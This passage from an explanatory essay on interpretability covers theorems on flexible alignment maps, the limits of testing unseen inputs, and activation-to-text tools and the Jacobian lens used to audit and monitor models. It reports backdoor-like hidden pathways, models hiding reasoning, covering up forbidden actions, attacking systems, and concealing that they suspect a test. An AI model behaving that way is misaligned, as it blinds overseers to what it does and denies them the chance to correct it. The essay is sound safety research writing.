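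1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but real language models seem able to produce every output.

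The theorem holds roughly because the map φ can carry out the whole algorithm by itself, using the network only to output the result. The second condition ensures that an activation identifies the input that produced it, so φ can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. The third ensures that φ⁻¹ can always find an activation that leads to the predicted answer. A debugger's map, such as "the four bytes at this address, read as an integer", is far too simple to contain an algorithm, which is part of why programmers can trust it.

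Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks. One task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records which of the two names repeats. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training. But an eight-layer flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step they tested, including before training, when the model's weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task. Flexible maps aligned them with the algorithm too, though less accurately after training than before. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

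In a simpler task, a small network received four vectors and had to say whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, the two intermediate answers were much easier to find in the first two layers than in the third, which suggests where the network computes and uses them. With flexible maps, every layer scored close to 100%, so the difference between layers that had suggested a location disappeared. The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, on which no map scored much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was too small for that algorithm.

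Restricting φ to linear functions restores much of the test's value. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. The test therefore seems to measure something real, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but admit they can't justify formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Networks also seem to encode some things nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. A researcher has to accept that risk or allow a more flexible map and have less confidence in the result.

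Testing on new examples helps with the choice. The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anybody could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. But it had done well on new prompts with familiar names, so the usual practice of holding back examples isn't strict enough. The test set has to differ in whatever the map could have memorised.

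### Inputs that nobody ran

A trace or a cache covers only the runs that took place. The simulator in Jonas and Kording's study was too slow to play the games and had no working joystick, so they recorded little more than the chip starting up. A transistor that matters only when a player presses a button could easily be among the 1,565 whose damage had no effect.

Recording more runs helps, but slowly. If a million prompts drawn at random from real use never trigger some behaviour, its true rate is probably below three in a million. (At that rate, a million prompts would all miss it about 5% of the time.) A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still produce it 3,000 times a day. The calculation doesn't apply to a user who knows a trigger and types it deliberately.

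Software testers can partly address this problem with coverage tools, which list the lines of code that no test has executed. If the line that deletes files on the first of April has never run, it appears on the list. A similar list of unused weights in a standard transformer would be empty after one prompt, because every weight takes part in every forward pass. Researchers could instead list neurons that have never been active. This would reveal the simplest of the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted, but not the ones they spread over 128 neurons, because those neurons all have ordinary values on ordinary prompts.

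Considering only realistic inputs, an idea that once attracted Olah, still leaves far too many, even though they are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Almost any object could enter any photograph from any side, and the result would be another realistic photograph. Olah's alternative, reading the weights, would cover every input, but the tiny language model near the start showed how hard that is. The verifiers described earlier can't yet handle large networks either.

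Developers can also monitor activations after release, when real users supply the inputs. They don't have to know the trigger in advance, provided the monitor can detect the behaviour when it occurs, but the monitor can't help with anything that hasn't happened yet.

### From complete explanation to translation

Full access is still an enormous advantage, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that no biological system allows anything like it. A neuroscientist can't return a brain to the exact state it was in a minute ago and change one neuron. A researcher with a model's weights can do the equivalent a thousand times in a morning, changing a different neuron each time to test a hypothesis quickly. Access also provides practically unlimited data for training tools to interpret activations, because every text run through the model yields matching activations.

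Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly relies on such tools. According to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. It hoped to do this by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

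Difficulty was only one reason. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and newer models can leave more out of that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. An explanation of every component would answer such questions, but a rough translation of a few activations might also be enough.

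Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate activations into text using two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and included details such as a user's occupation when the conversation revealed it.

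During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters to auditors because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's work on the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly influenced how he thinks interpretability research should proceed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the translators to automated agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

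However, nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true. The first model only has to write something the second can use to rebuild the activation, and a false sentence could work if both models use it consistently. The first model is also an extremely flexible map, so the problem Sutter and colleagues raised applies here too. The model might infer a plausible thought from the topic of the text when the activation contains only the topic. Having to rebuild the activation limits this but doesn't rule it out, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

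Anthropic is also developing a more restricted tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients, which here describes how small changes to a middle-layer activation affect later values. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives one linear map per layer, which the lens uses to turn an activation into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise. They sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a map to each, and gave the noisy clusters little or no weight in the average. The new version picks out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better, though they call this result preliminary and still had to filter out spurious words. A linear map leaves much less room for invention than a language model does, but its list of words is harder to interpret than a sentence.

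Tools that translate activations into text are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production. Lindsey's update describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
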